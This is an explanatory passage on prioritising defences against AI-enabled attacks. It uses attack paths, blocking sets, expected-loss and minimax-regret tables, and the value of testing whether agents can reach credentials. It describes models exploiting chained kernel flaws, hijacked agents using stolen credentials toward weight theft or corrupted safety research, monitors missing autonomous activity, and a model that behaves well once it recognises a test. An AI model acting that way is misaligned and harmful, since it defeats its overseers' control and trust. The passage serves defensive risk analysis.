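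Carlini and colleagues still recommend hard barriers, such as randomising where the core of an operating system sits in memory. Yet Mythos Preview got around this protection on Linux by exploiting a flaw that revealed the memory layout. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws into a working attack that gave an ordinary user more control over the machine. It failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws it found remotely, even after several thousand scans, because of the system's layered defences. A barrier that persistence alone can't defeat may still depend on an assumption, such as the secrecy of the memory layout. The team should write that assumption beside the barrier and check it, as Yudkowsky would advise.

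Friction can still help if failed attempts raise alerts, as in the attack-tree models. If 5% of failed searches for a credential alerted the company and ended the attack, an agent that could otherwise search indefinitely would succeed only about 17% of the time.

### Steps that several chains share

A blocking set is a set of steps that would stop every known path if all of them were prevented. No single step appears in all four paths in the example, so the team can't block them all with one fix. Two perfect fixes would be enough. A review that catches every altered result would block A and B, and a control that stops the weights from leaving by any route would block C and D.

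If the team can make only one fix, it can look for the step that accounts for the most risk. Taking over an agent and obtaining a credential both appear in paths A and C. Since nobody can reliably stop a language model from following planted text, the credential step is the better target. Blocking it would remove 0.4 of the 0.5 percentage points of risk for corrupted research and 0.8 of the 1 percentage point for theft, or 80% of each.

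Following Anthropic's advice, a company could replace long-lived credentials with short-lived ones tied to verified hardware, and make each service accept requests only from the programs that need it. An agent that found another program's credential could then not use it. But if one server issued the credentials for both systems and an attacker took it over, the fix would fail against both harms at once.

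Larger studies can also reveal steps that several scenarios share. Across SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running their own code and causing the final damage, although the benefit varied a lot within each tactic. A defender could start with these tactics but would still have to check that one fix works in several scenarios, because two attacks may get into a network in completely different ways.

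*Consequence Prevention* (Jackson, 2008) recommends combining measures that prevent attacks with measures that limit their effects, and choosing ones that perform well across many possible futures. Limiting what a compromised agent can access is one such measure, since it helps regardless of how the attacker took over the agent.

### Choosing one fix

Suppose the team also considers the data leak, and estimates a loss and a range of probabilities for each scenario. The upper limits allow for repeated attempts and mistakes in the model.

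| Scenario | Loss | Lowest probability | Best guess | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 10 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Weight theft | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Corrupted safety research | 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 30% |

Multiplying each loss by its best-guess probability gives expected losses of 0.5 for the leak, 1 for theft and 0.5 for corrupted research. At the highest probabilities, they are 2, 10 and 30. At the lowest, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01.

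The team can afford one of three fixes. Each costs the same and completely removes one risk. The next table shows the total expected loss that would remain and the maximum regret for each fix.

| Fix | Loss at best guesses | Loss at highest probabilities | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 42 | 30 |
| Stop the data leak | 1.5 | 40 | 29.9 |
| Stop weight theft | 1.0 | 32 | 29.9 |
| Protect safety research | 1.5 | 12 | 9.99 |

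If the team goes by its best guesses about the probabilities, it should stop weight theft, which removes 1 of the total expected loss of 2. If it wants to minimize the worst-case loss, it should protect safety research, which removes 30 of the total worst-case loss of 42.

Minimax regret also favours protecting research. If the team chose to stop theft, its regret would be greatest if theft had its lowest probability and corrupted research its highest, because it would have removed an expected loss of 0.1 when it could have removed 30. If it protected research, its regret would be greatest in the reverse case, where it would have removed 0.01 when it could have removed 10.

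Now suppose the team can instead fix the shared credential step for the same price, and this removes 80% of both the theft and research risks throughout their ranges. The three results are:

- Best guesses: 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.8
- Highest probabilities: 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 10
- Maximum regret: 30 − 0.8 × (30 + 0.1) = 5.92

The shared fix has the greatest regret when corrupted research has its highest probability and theft has its lowest, because protecting research alone would then have removed more. Even so, the shared fix is better than every separate fix under all three rules, so the team can choose it without first agreeing on how to handle uncertainty.

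A weaker shared fix, such as replacing only some of the credentials, might remove 50% of both risks. It loses under every rule:

| Fix | Loss at best guesses | Loss at highest probabilities | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate fix | 1.0 (theft) | 12 (research) | 9.99 (research) |
| Shared fix, 80% effective | 0.8 | 10 | 5.92 |
| Shared fix, 50% effective | 1.25 | 22 | 14.95 |

The shared fix ranks first under all three rules only if it removes more than 75% of both risks. At 70%, it would still rank first on best guesses and on regret, but its worst case would be 14, compared with 12 for protecting research. The team should therefore check how much of each risk goes through the credential step before committing to the fix.

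A small doubt about the estimates can also change the ranking by best guesses. Suppose the team thinks there is a small chance that the true probability of corrupted research is 30%, and otherwise keeps its estimate of 0.5%. If that chance is above 1.7%, the average probability of corrupted research exceeds 1%. Protecting research then ranks above stopping theft on expected loss too, provided the average probability of theft stays at 1%.

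### When to test before defending

Perhaps nobody knows whether a usable credential is within an agent's reach, and the 10% for obtaining one is the team's estimate of the chance that one is, rather than the odds that a tedious search succeeds. If one is within reach, an agent will find it, and the probabilities of corrupted research and theft are 4.1% and 8.2%. If not, they are 0.1% and 0.2%. Weighted by the 10% chance, the averages are still 0.5% and 1%.

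Suppose every fix uses resources worth 1.5, in the same units as the losses. Without more information, none is worth making. Stopping theft would reduce losses by 1.0 on average, and the 80% shared fix would reduce them by 1.2.

The team could instead spend 0.05 on checking whether an agent can reach a credential. There is a 10% chance that it finds one. Blocking the credential step would then prevent an expected loss of 12, for a net gain of 10.5 after paying for the fix. The value of the test is:

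0.1 × (12 − 1.5) − 0.05 = 1.0

The test is therefore worth more than any of the defences, which would all lose money if the team bought them without testing. Even if the test missed half of the reachable credentials, it would still be worth about 0.48. But a test has no value in this calculation if the team would make the same choice whatever the result, or if the result would come too late to act on.

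Sometimes a test finds a flaw that is cheap to repair, so most of the cost of the defence is in finding it. AISI's exercise on its cloud platform used less than £1,000 of model time in total, and the engineers fixed the flaws it found. The exercise also tested whether attackers would be detected. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials.

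Trying a step can also correct a mistake that people would make from reading the code. In the FreeBSD case, building the attack showed that a standard protection against memory errors didn't cover the vulnerable part of the program. Carlini and colleagues say they might have expected that protection to stop the attack. For ordinary networks, Anthropic suggests that a company run a few tests from Atomic Red Team, a free library of small, safe attack steps, and check which ones its logs detect. Anthropic estimates that this takes one afternoon.

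Tests of a system's permissions are easier to interpret than tests of a model's intentions. A person can check whether a credential is readable without relying on the model to behave naturally. But a model that would choose to corrupt research could recognise a test and behave well during it, so researchers should adjust their probability estimate less when such a test finds no sabotage.

### When to reopen a rating

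Estimates that depend on AI capability can become outdated within months, so the team should record what would change each one and watch the bottleneck most closely. In March 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April report, Mythos Preview produced 181. Any rating that relied on exploitation being difficult would have needed revision after a month.

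New information about a flaw can make an attack easier, just as a new model can. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to build attacks from them succeeded. Publishing a security update can therefore make an attack easier on every machine that hasn't installed it. Anthropic advises companies to update internet-facing software within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

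For the credential step, the team might reopen the rating if any of the following happens:

- a model obtains a forbidden credential in a test
- the company gives agents access to a new system
- someone demonstrates another way to reach the weights or the safety results
- an engineer turns off the hardware check or extends the life of the tokens
- three months pass without a review.

Crossing a capability threshold is a reason to reassess the whole scenario, even if it doesn't show how large the risk has become. The team should assign someone to watch for each event and give that person the authority to reopen the rating.
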